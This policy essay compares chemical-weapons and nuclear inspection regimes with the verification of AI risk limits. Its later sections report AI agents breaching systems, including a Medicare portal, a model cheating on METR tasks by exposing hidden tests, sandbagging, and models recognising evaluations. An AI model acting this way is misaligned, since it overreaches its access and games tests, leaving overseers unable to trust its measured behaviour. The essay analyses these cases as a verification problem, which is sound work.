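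In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington for Tucker's workshop and worked through a hypothetical case. In it, the United States suspects a country of making nerve agent at an undeclared chemical complex of about 700 acres. An American doctor has met a worker who talked of "gas warfare agents", two managers have mentioned a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order in an intercepted phone call, and infrared images show unusual work at night.

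The OPCW decides to send 30 inspectors, but commercial flights have few seats left and no charter is available, so the team has to travel in batches. The experts recommended sending a small advance party to start watching the exits, because a slow arrival would give the accused state even more time.

Laboratory work was another bottleneck. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site. Inspectors would need to take them within roughly the first 36 hours to have results before leaving. The OPCW uses "blinding" software to protect commercial secrets. At its strictest setting, the software shows only whether a sample contains one of the most dangerous listed chemicals, without naming it, so the chemist cannot tell whether the machine is working properly. The experts suggested doing the full analysis with the accused state's officials in the room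 instead.

The experts disagreed with the fictional inspectors' decision to accept five randomly chosen rooms out of 15 in a research laboratory. Random selection works well for identical storage bunkers, but each room in a laboratory may be used for something different, so several experts wanted the team to walk past all the open doors before choosing.

The experts at the workshop did not expect inspectors to find filled chemical shells, because a guilty government would rather refuse entry, which would do it less harm than being caught. At best the team would find a "whiff of cordite", such as purchase records that did not match the plant's stated business. The experts still thought a first request was long overdue, and that one or two a year would be good for the treaty.

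### What the accuser has to lose

Nobody outside government can be sure why a state never made a particular request, because officials seldom explain what they decided not to do. But the cases show which of the usual explanations are plausible.

A state that requests a challenge inspection may expose its intelligence sources. It need not name them in the request, but inspectors have only three and a half days and need to know where to look. In the workshop's scenario, the two managers would learn from any mention of the phone call that someone had been listening. Tucker's experts assumed that any information given to the Council would reach 41 governments and probably leak. This is consistent with the United States repeating its accusations against Iran for years without requesting an inspection.

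The wish to protect intelligence explains the Syrian case less well. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a building in Douma, near Damascus, and killed about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Greengarden cites an arms control expert, Paul Walker, who asked why a government with such specific intelligence had not requested an inspection first. By bombing the sites, the allies revealed which places they suspected, though they could still hide how they knew. Governments evidently give up some secrets when they want to make a case, as Britain did when it declassified intelligence about Russia's nerve agent programme after the Novichok attack in Salisbury that year.

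Another risk is that the inspectors find nothing. Legally, that would not prove innocence, but the accused state could present it as proof. The United States faced a similar problem in 1993, before the treaty was in force, when it insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found none.

After an inspection that found nothing, an accuser would probably keep its freedom to act but find it harder to persuade others. The OPCW inspected Syria's Barzah research centre, near Damascus, twice in 2017 under a special decision of its Executive Council. Its inspectors found no listed chemicals in their samples and saw no activity that broke the treaty. The United States still bombed Barzah, along with other Syrian sites, in April 2018, five months after the second inspection, but the clean results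 gave critics, including Greengarden, a reason to question the choice of target. Greengarden also doubts that the two inspections settled much. Syria had more than five weeks between the first notice and the first visit, partly because it asked for a delay on security grounds, and the inspectors did not see every area. A third round in November 2018 gave his doubts some support, because it detected a listed chemical that the OPCW then spent years asking Syria to explain.

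A challenge inspection after Salisbury could easily have found nothing. An assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which a laboratory can move or destroy in an hour. The treaty also lets each state keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for permitted purposes such as testing gas masks. Novichoks were not on the lists in 2018, so if Russia had limited the laboratory tests to listed chemicals, as it could have, the blinding software would not have reported a Novichok in the sample. Members closed that gap by listing these agents in 2019, with effect from 2020.

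The accused state may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought this a "distinct possibility" and expected the target to be a military base or large chemical plant, where a lengthy shutdown could cost the Defense Department or a company millions of dollars. After the Salisbury poisoning, Russian officials suggested that the Novichok might have come from Porton Down, Britain's nearby chemical defence laboratory. Moscow would probably have named that site if it had retaliated against a British request.

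States with many secrets fear retaliation most, and they tend to be the states whose satellites and spies could support a request. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain the absence of requests, however. Cuba accused the United States of breaking the treaty at its Guantanamo Bay base but did not request an inspection, even though Cuba had far fewer military secrets to lose.

The last danger for a state requesting an inspection is being accused of abuse. John Bolton, then a senior US arms control official, complained in January 2002 that some members wrongly treated challenge inspections as an abuse of political power. The formal penalty is mild, and the workshop understood that a finding of abuse would need the support of two-thirds of the Council. An American request against Syria would have been very hard to call frivolous after hundreds of reported attacks. A request against Iran would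 have been easier to criticize, because the two countries were enemies and nobody had pointed to a recent victim.

Each of these dangers has grown the longer challenge inspections have gone unused. Because no state has ever requested one, the first request will look like an extraordinary accusation, and other governments will expect it to expose a clear violation. Tucker's experts worried about this after five years without a request.

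### The routes that states used instead

In Syria, governments mostly relied on investigating attacks after they happened. An OPCW fact-finding mission, created in 2014, interviewed witnesses and tested samples to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but at first it did not identify who. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the treaty's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators itself.

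A challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 members of the Council object, and Russia has no veto there. Western governments had a procedure that Russia could not block, but they chose to create a new one because they wanted to know who had dropped a particular cylinder, and a search of a suspected factory might not have told them.

The Barzah visits were a compromise between a routine inspection and a challenge inspection. The Council ordered two visits a year, so its members shared the political responsibility that a single accuser would have borne alone, but the visits lacked the surprise of a challenge inspection.

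A change of government in Syria achieved more than any of these procedures. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited the OPCW in. A year later, the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reported that inspectors had visited 23 sites and that more than 100 places beyond the 26 Assad had declared might be involved. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the government handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons in May 2026. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions that August.

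So there was something to find, at least by the end of Assad's rule, but a challenge inspection might not have found it. The accusing state has to pick a site, and with more than 100 candidates even a good intelligence service could have picked the wrong one. The inspectors of 2026 also had documents, witnesses and a host government that wanted them to succeed.

After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited the OPCW to take its own samples in the city, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the British identification of the poison. Germany asked for similar help in 2020, when the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was in a Berlin hospital. In 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia about Navalny under the milder part of Article IX, a step that is supposed to come before a challenge inspection. Russia denied responsibility and replied with questions of its own. The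 45 states did not believe Russia's answer, but they did not request a challenge inspection.

A challenge inspection would be a poor way to investigate the main accusation in Ukraine. Ukraine and its allies say that Russian troops use riot control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield. The treaty bans using these chemicals as a method of warfare but lets states keep them for policing, so finding tear gas in a Russian depot would prove very little. The useful evidence is in the trenches where the grenades land, and Ukraine can invite the OPCW to examine it without asking Russia.

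Ukraine published a national report in November 2026. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain said OPCW staff had found that the report's methods met their own standard, and called for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible" as the next step. Chemical attacks have also been reported in Sudan, and Britain asked the government there to finish a national investigation and share the results.

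These routes spare an accuser most of the dangers of a challenge inspection. A state that has been attacked already has evidence it can show, so it doesn't have to expose a spy, and it risks little by inviting inspectors onto its own territory. The treaty's procedure for alleged use is also tougher in some respects. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, inspectors should set out within 24 hours of a request, and the managed access rules do not apply.

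A victim can invite inspectors only after a chemical attack, so these invitations will not uncover a stockpile that has never been used. Challenge inspections were designed to find such stockpiles, and the United States suspected Iran of having one.

### The IAEA's special inspections

The IAEA has a comparable power under comprehensive safeguards agreements. It can ask for a special inspection if the information it has is not enough to do its job. Because the agency makes the request, no government has to accuse another or fear an inspection in return.

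The IAEA has hardly used special inspections. It carried some out in Romania in 1992, at the invitation of a new government that wanted to clear up what the Ceaușescu dictatorship had done. The one well-known request to an unwilling state went to North Korea.

North Korea had told the agency in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's samples pointed to several occasions, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it declared. American satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that seemed to hold waste from plutonium separation, and North Korea had apparently tried to disguise one of them. Waste from an undeclared separation would have helped to settle whether North Korea had more plutonium.

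In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. The Board looked at the American photographs and backed him. North Korea said the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. In March it announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in April the Board reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production but postponed the question of what it had produced in the past, and the inspectors never got the access Blix had asked for.

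The episode supports what Tucker's experts later said, that a guilty state would rather refuse an inspection than be found out. It also shows that a refusal can be informative, since the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement without seeing the waste. Washington had to show foreign governments its satellite photographs to secure this finding, but the disclosure did it little harm. The more serious consequence was the crisis that followed, in which the United States considered bombing Yongbyon.

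In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria that the IAEA came to believe was very likely a secret reactor. Syria allowed inspectors to visit once, in 2008, then refused to let them return or see other sites that might be connected. Some governments and analysts urged the IAEA to request a special inspection. It never did, and in 2011 its Board found Syria in non-compliance on the evidence it already had.

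Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection, because the IAEA, a neutral agency with no counter-request to fear, has been almost as reluctant to use its special inspections. Both procedures amount to a public accusation. Complementary access under the Additional Protocol serves some of the same purposes, and the IAEA uses it regularly, partly because a visit to resolve an inconsistency doesn't imply that anyone has accused the state of building a bomb.

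### Does an unused right still deter?

Challenge inspections may deter a government from building a secret weapons plant because inspectors could visit at any time. No site is exempt, the right to request an inspection never lapses, and a Security Council veto cannot block one. The most encouraging evidence that inspectors could detect violations comes from Karen Jansen, a US Army officer who had led UN inspections in Iraq. In a passage quoted by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, she argued that a trained inspector can tell when something is wrong even after months of cleaning up. Her colleagues had found machinery for making chemical bomb casings in a sugar factory in Mosul.

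US intelligence analysts drew the opposite lesson from the same inspections. The teams in Iraq had far wider powers than challenge inspectors would have, but still could not establish how many chemical weapons Iraq had made. Both readings can be right, since inspectors may be better at noticing that a state is hiding something than at measuring how much.

Even good inspectors deter violations only if a state is likely to request an inspection. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner considering a violation thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance each year that a rival will request an inspection of his plant, and a one-in-three chance that the inspectors would then find persuasive evidence. His yearly risk of exposure this way is one in sixty. Since no state has requested an inspection in nearly thirty years, he has good reason to think that one in twenty is too high.

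Syria is the clearest failure of deterrence. It joined the treaty in 2013 but kept undeclared weapons and went on using chlorine and sarin, so the threat of a challenge inspection evidently did not stop it. Syria was also an extreme case, because its government was fighting for survival with Russia's support and used the weapons so openly that exposure can hardly have been its main worry.

Successful deterrence would be harder to see. Most members have never built a secret chemical arsenal, but many of them never wanted one, and nobody can say how many others gave up the idea because inspectors might come. In 1994 the Senate committee expected the treaty to restrain countries that were unsure whether chemical weapons were worth having, but probably not to deter those most committed to them. Syria's record fits the prediction about committed countries, while the prediction about unsure ones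 remains untested.

On this evidence, the right to a challenge inspection has probably lost most of its force against a determined violator. It may still have some value as a threat, because an accused government that ignores questions cannot rule out a request for an inspection. That value depends on other governments believing that some state would eventually make such a request.

Tucker's experts could see how to restore that belief but not which state would make the first request. A request over something trivial would make the procedure look petty, and one without solid grounds could harm the treaty as much as no request at all. A request in a serious case would carry the risks that had deterred states before. Some experts wanted governments to start requesting inspections on weaker evidence, so that an inspection would no longer seem such a grave accusation, but they expected many members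 to object.

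## Why states do not trust a rival's own reports

Without challenge inspections, the OPCW's inspectors have relied mainly on governments' own declarations. Other governments have to decide how far to believe a declaration written by the state they are worried about.

### Why a tidy declaration proves little

An honest state may still file a report with errors, because its officials may miscount old shells or lose the records of a closed laboratory, and correct the mistake later. A state that is hiding weapons has more reason to be accurate in the parts of its report that inspectors can check, since an obvious error would bring them back with questions.

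Suppose that 100 states file reports and 10 of them are hiding weapons. The hiding states are careful, so 9 of the 10 file reports without obvious errors, as do 72 of the 90 honest states. A report without obvious errors therefore comes from a hiding state in 9 cases out of 81, or about 11 percent. A rival would have put the chance at 10 percent before reading the report, so reading it barely changes the rival's estimate.

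The IAEA learned in Iraq that visiting the listed sites doesn't solve this, so it now treats a state's reports as only one of its sources. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the agency compares them with what its inspectors collect and with outside information, such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other states. A government that lies then has to keep its story consistent with evidence it doesn't control, which is harder than writing a report that is merely consistent with itself. Even so, inspectors can take many years to prove that a declaration is false.

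### Syria's declaration, 2013–2026

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. The United States was threatening air strikes at the time. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. It also declared 27 production facilities. In 2014, ships took the chemicals abroad to be destroyed. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

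Syria's disarmament was real and large in scale, but the declaration behind it was false. Syria at first listed four chemical warfare agents and added a fifth after talks with the OPCW. Almost three years into the process, inspectors' samples had revealed four more agents that Syria had not adequately explained, according to Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020). Syria also denied ever making weapons at one site, but the OPCW concluded from samples and other evidence that nerve agent had been produced or loaded into weapons there.

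In late 2020 inspectors sampled several large containers and found a warfare agent that Syria had never declared making. Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021) reports that Syria's explanation did not satisfy the OPCW. The OPCW (2022) reported that it was still waiting for a declaration it had requested in October 2020.

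By September 2021 Syria had amended its chemical weapons declaration 17 times. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) attributes the amendments to investigators' discoveries. If that is right, Syria was mostly admitting what inspectors had already found, so the amendments reflected the inspectors' progress more than the full extent of Syria's chemical weapons.

Some of the omissions could have been honest mistakes, since a country at war may keep poor records. But by May 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 formal issues it had opened since 2014. Its specialists held no rounds of consultations with the Syrian authorities for more than two and a half years, until October 2023.

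Other governments read the same record differently. In December 2023, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that Syria had fully met its obligations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*. Russia could keep defending its ally's declaration because inspectors had found chemical traces and contradictions but no hidden stockpile.

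Inspectors found hidden weapons in Syria only after Assad's fall, when the new government helped them reach sites he had never declared. In early May 2026, a team visited several of these sites in the coastal north and the centre of the country and found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. Syrian officials counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions (Karabacak and Demir, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). The bombs resembled those used in a 2017 attack in Hama province, and the other munitions resembled those used in Ghouta in 2013.

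In June, more than twelve and a half years after Syria joined the treaty, the new government corrected the declaration it had inherited. It added the munitions, a production facility and two storage facilities.

The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014. After the chemical munitions were discovered, its director-general, Fernando Arias, said that the old regime had "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" the organisation, in a statement quoted by Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. He was right in that the OPCW never certified the declaration as complete, but the munitions stayed hidden for as long as Assad was in power.

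The resemblance to munitions used in 2013 and 2017 does not establish when Syria made the ones that inspectors found. Some may date from after the original declaration, though Syria would have had to declare them either way. Russia's delegate questioned the discovery, telling the Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that its findings needed careful checking, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

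Even a cooperative government has struggled to write a complete declaration. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025) recounts that Syria's new authorities told the organisation they did not know which parts of the programme Assad had not declared. Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed records. After Syria reported 75 undeclared cylinders to the OPCW, they disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the army opened an investigation. In November 2026, inspectors identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Syria's state news agency.

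An incomplete declaration is not always a lie, but a rival may be unable to tell whether it is. Finding out also takes money. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that late payments by member states, particularly the United States, could force the OPCW to cut its work in Syria.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Syria at least had to list its weapons and admit inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, banned members from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it required neither step and created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of breaking the ban could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

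In 1975 the Soviet Union told the disarmament conference in Geneva that it had none of the agents or weapons that the Biological Weapons Convention banned. In fact it was expanding its programme. In the early 1970s it had created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. Scientists there and in separate military laboratories worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

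The programme nearly came to light in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet officials repeated this explanation in the United States with medical evidence, and some American scientists found it plausible.

By then treaty members had agreed to exchange annual reports, starting in 1987, on their high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports were meant to build confidence, but nobody had the right to check them. The Soviet Union took part without admitting that it had a weapons programme.

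Insiders eventually exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the work. The British and American governments raised his account privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the Biological Weapons Convention's failure to detect the programme to a lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting.

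The Soviet government let a joint British and American team visit four institutes in January 1991. The hosts had time to prepare and denied the work was for weapons. The visitors left convinced that it was, but they had found no stockpile to prove it. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That autumn Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat now known as Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and gave a fuller account.

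The first well-placed defector came forward fourteen years after the Soviet statement in Geneva, and Yeltsin's admission came after seventeen years. Even then the record remained incomplete, because a later agreement on mutual visits broke down before Western inspectors entered the main Russian military laboratories.

Soviet officials distrusted American reports as well. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed this was a lie, and that he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them disused. He had an interest in explaining his past this way, so his account needs some caution. If he is right, the United States told the truth for two decades without convincing him or his colleagues.

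Governments later negotiated over adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected a proposed method, partly because it feared inspectors would expose companies' secrets. Members still rely mainly on each other's reports.

### How a false report can help inspectors

It doesn't follow that declarations are useless. A false claim gives inspectors something specific to contradict, which a refusal to answer does not.

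Suppose that, in the earlier example of 81 tidy reports, samples contradict 3 of the 9 false reports. They also contradict 3 of the 72 honest ones, because second-hand equipment can carry old residue. A contradiction then raises the chance that a state is hiding weapons from about 11 percent to 50 percent, while finding no contradiction lowers it only to 8 percent. In this example, inspectors learn far more from finding a contradiction than from finding none.

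The Soviet explanation for Sverdlovsk, that the victims had eaten bad meat, eventually failed because it was detailed enough to test. Bad meat should mostly have damaged the gut, but tissue samples that two local pathologists had kept from the autopsies showed that the victims had breathed in the anthrax spores. An American-led team later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. The Soviet story still lasted for more than a decade because foreign scientists could not investigate in the city until 1992.

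Governments had expected the UN's inspectors in Iraq mainly to confirm what Iraq declared in 1991. *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders, Hart and colleagues, 2003) describes how Iraq's inaccurate reports forced the inspectors to investigate instead. The reports misled them, but each discrepancy also gave them a reason to ask for another document or visit another site.

Syria's declaration helped inspectors too. The undeclared agent in the large containers mattered because it contradicted Syria's own account of what it had made. Repeated contradictions gave other governments grounds to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021, although they did not lead inspectors to the hidden bombs. The declaration also committed Syria to giving up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syria had to surrender these to use them as cover for the rest.

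Syria and the Soviet Union are a biased sample, because both governments eventually lost power and their successors had reasons to disclose the false declarations. A state that filed a more careful false report and stayed in power might never be found out, so nobody can use these two cases to estimate how often states lie or how long a typical lie lasts.

### What AI developers report about themselves

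Leading AI developers have published reports on their own models, called system cards, since 2019. These describe what a model can do, what risks the company sees and how it tested for them. Krawec compares them with the reports that some states voluntarily send the IAEA. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds further voluntary measures.

The IAEA receives voluntary reports as well as compulsory ones and can compare both with what its inspectors find. A system card is harder to check, because readers can try the model once it is public but usually cannot see the training records or the tests the company left out of the card. Even an honest developer may be wrong, because tests can miss some of what a model is able to do.

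Incident reports are easier to check, at least in part, because other people may have been affected. In 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic published an account of breaches its models committed during misconfigured tests.

In cases like these, the operator of the affected system can check its own records for traces of the intrusion, such as when it happened and what the intruder opened. An outside reviewer could compare those records with the developer's account, but could not learn from them what instructions the model had, how the developer had set up the test, or whether the same thing happened in other tests. Outsiders have to take the developer's word on those points unless the developer also opens its records to them.

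The delay before disclosure has the same problem. It consists of the time a company takes to notice an event and the time it then takes to tell anyone. A victim's records may show when the event happened, and the disclosure date is public, but the date when the company first noticed usually comes from the company itself. Outsiders who know only the total delay can't tell a company that was slow to notice from one that knew and kept quiet.

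Both of these incidents became public within the year, much sooner than in the Syrian and Soviet cases. The comparison is not fair, though, because those states were deliberately hiding weapons programmes they had promised not to have, while the developers were dealing with events that had left traces on other people's computers. It is also impossible to measure the delay for an incident that nobody has disclosed.

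Still, Anthropic did publish bad news about its own models. It may have wanted to help others avoid the same mistake, keep its customers' trust, or speak before someone else did. Whatever the reason, this is evidence that a developer will sometimes report embarrassing events. It is weaker evidence that a company would report a dangerous ability it discovered in an unreleased model, because there may be no victim who could reveal it first.

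### From a company's report to a government's

Under an agreed AI risk level, a government would probably have to report to its rivals, and much of its information would come from companies. Whoever writes a report has different reasons to mislead, and different people can check it, depending on whether it goes to the public, a regulator or a foreign government.

| Report | Why the author might shade it | Who could check it |
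|---|---|---|
| A company to the public | To protect sales and reputation | Customers, researchers and anyone harmed, mostly without access to internal records |
| A company to its own government | To avoid restrictions or keep public contracts | Officials, who may be able to demand records and punish false statements |
| A government to a rival | To protect a military or economic lead | The rival's intelligence services, and inspectors if a treaty allows them |

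A company's openness with the public is weak evidence of what its government would tell a rival. The government might order the same company to keep quiet about a military model, or leave that model out of its report. It might also report in good faith and still be wrong, because a developer had misled it or had not understood its own system. Syria's new government was in a similar position when it inherited a declaration it could not complete.

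Companies might tell a regulator in confidence what they keep from the public, so a public report that lacks detail does not show that a government would cheat. Krawec suggests that developers could list all the chips and other equipment in a data centre for a central authority. She thinks they would be more willing to do so if the list stayed confidential, as states' declarations to the IAEA do. She rates this as hard to achieve for now because no such authority exists.

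Confidential reporting might satisfy a developer's own government without reassuring a rival. Suppose an American company gives Washington an accurate account of a new model, and officials check it against the company's records. Washington then tells Beijing that the model is within the agreed risk level. Beijing has not seen the records, and it cannot question the company's engineers or punish them for lying. Even if the US government's summary were entirely true, Beijing would have to take it on trust.

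## What inspectors would need to see to check an AI risk level

If China did not trust the United States' summary, it could ask for inspectors, but they would need something to measure. The most direct evidence about the chance of a catastrophe is how often catastrophes happen, but governments would agree on a limit in the hope that none ever does.

### Thirty thousand years without a catastrophe

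Suppose a treaty requires that each AI system have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that no system has caused one so far. Call one system running for one year a system-year. If the true chance were exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of getting through n system-years without a catastrophe would be:

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the chance is lower, inspectors need a clean record so long that it would have had at most a 5 percent probability at the limit:

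n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years with 100 systems in operation. A limit of one in a million would take about 3 million system-years. A more realistic record of ten systems running for three years without a catastrophe would only show that the yearly chance was below about 9.5 percent.

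Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the system-years as independent. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so a million copies running for a year provide far less evidence than a million separate trials would. Developers also replace their models often, and an old model's clean record is weak evidence about its successor.

Inspectors could instead count smaller incidents, such as break-ins by AI agents. These are common enough to count, but nobody knows how many correspond to one catastrophe. Ordinary testing has a similar limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's flagship model, warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

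### From risk to computing power

A treaty would therefore have to limit a substitute for risk that inspectors can check. The usual candidates are test results and the amount of computation used in training. Risk depends partly on what a model can do, tests estimate what it can do, and the amount of training computation roughly predicts the test results. Each step away from risk itself loses some information about the danger.

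A limit on capability doesn't account for how a model is secured and released. Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into computer networks. One developer keeps its model on guarded machines and filters users' requests. The other publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run it without filters. The second model is more dangerous, but a capability limit would either allow both or prohibit both.

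A capability limit also doesn't account for whether a model would do harm unprompted. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, thinks capability is still the more important limiting factor for a catastrophic loss of control, but expects models' tendencies to matter more as they improve. If so, a capability limit will cover less of the risk each year.

If inspectors use test results as a stand-in for capability, they lose certainty about what a model cannot do. A model that writes a working attack has shown that it can, but a failure has several possible explanations: the model may lack the skill, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that AI tests in general can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent.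 A treaty that banned a capability would require proof that the model lacks it.

Inspectors can learn even less about a particular model from its training compute. Two training runs that use the same amount of compute can produce very different models if one developer has better data or methods. The *Summary* by MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt frontier AI development, calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors could confirm perfect compliance with a compute limit or a maximum test score even though the rule did not address the danger that governments cared about.

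### One model, three results

Test results are closer to the danger than chips are and easier to check than risk, but they can be unstable, as METR's attempt to measure one model in June 2026 shows.

METR gives models software tasks and compares their results with the time a skilled person needs for each task. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

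METR detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested in the same set-up. On some tasks, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measurement depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
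|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | METR gave none |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Suppose a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 100 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would comply under METR's usual rule but would break the treaty if cheating counted as success. If the cheating attempts were discarded, the estimate would be below the limit, but its interval would extend far above it.

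Rerunning the tests would not settle the disagreement, which is about what counts as success. An employer who wants working software would count cheating as a failure, but a model that cheats has also shown some of the skill that a government would fear in AI agents that break into computers. Negotiators would have to decide in advance how to score cheating, including kinds that nobody has seen yet.

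METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable way to advise the public, but a rival government would have less reason to accept scores supplied by the developer.

### Models that recognise a test

A second problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than the same company's older ones.

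This measures an ability that the researchers asked the models to use. It does not show how often a model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested, or whether it then acts differently. Models do sometimes consider this unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a web-research test called BrowseComp, guessed that it was being evaluated on that test.

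Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who added or removed a model's written reasoning about being tested and changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes with open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Recognition therefore does not invalidate every test, but inspectors could not assume that their own tests were unaffected.

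According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

Fewer such remarks would not necessarily mean that a model is less aware of being tested. The trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected a test less often, or it may have mentioned its suspicions less often. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat voiced awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness.

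Looking inside a model can help inspectors. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic monitored internal signals associated with being tested and found one group of them genuinely active in about one in 1,000 training transcripts. But this method requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers guard closely.

METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly in its tests, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because they may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a test before release cannot settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A clean test result, like a tidy declaration, could be the result of concealment, so inspectors would need to see more than the result.

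### What each check would expose

Inspectors could look at five main things. Each needs a different kind of access, and each puts them close to secrets unrelated to the agreed AI risk level.

| What inspectors check | Access they need | Commercial or military secrets beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Sales and shipping records, visits to chip factories and data centres, cameras that show chips staying in place | A state's total computing capacity, its supply bottlenecks, and which sites do military or intelligence work |
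| Training records | Logs of chip use, the training code and data, and sometimes a rerun of part of the work | Algorithms, data sources, failed experiments, release schedules and other customers' work |
| Model weights | The weights themselves, or a controlled way to run and examine them | The finished product, including anything it learned from classified data |
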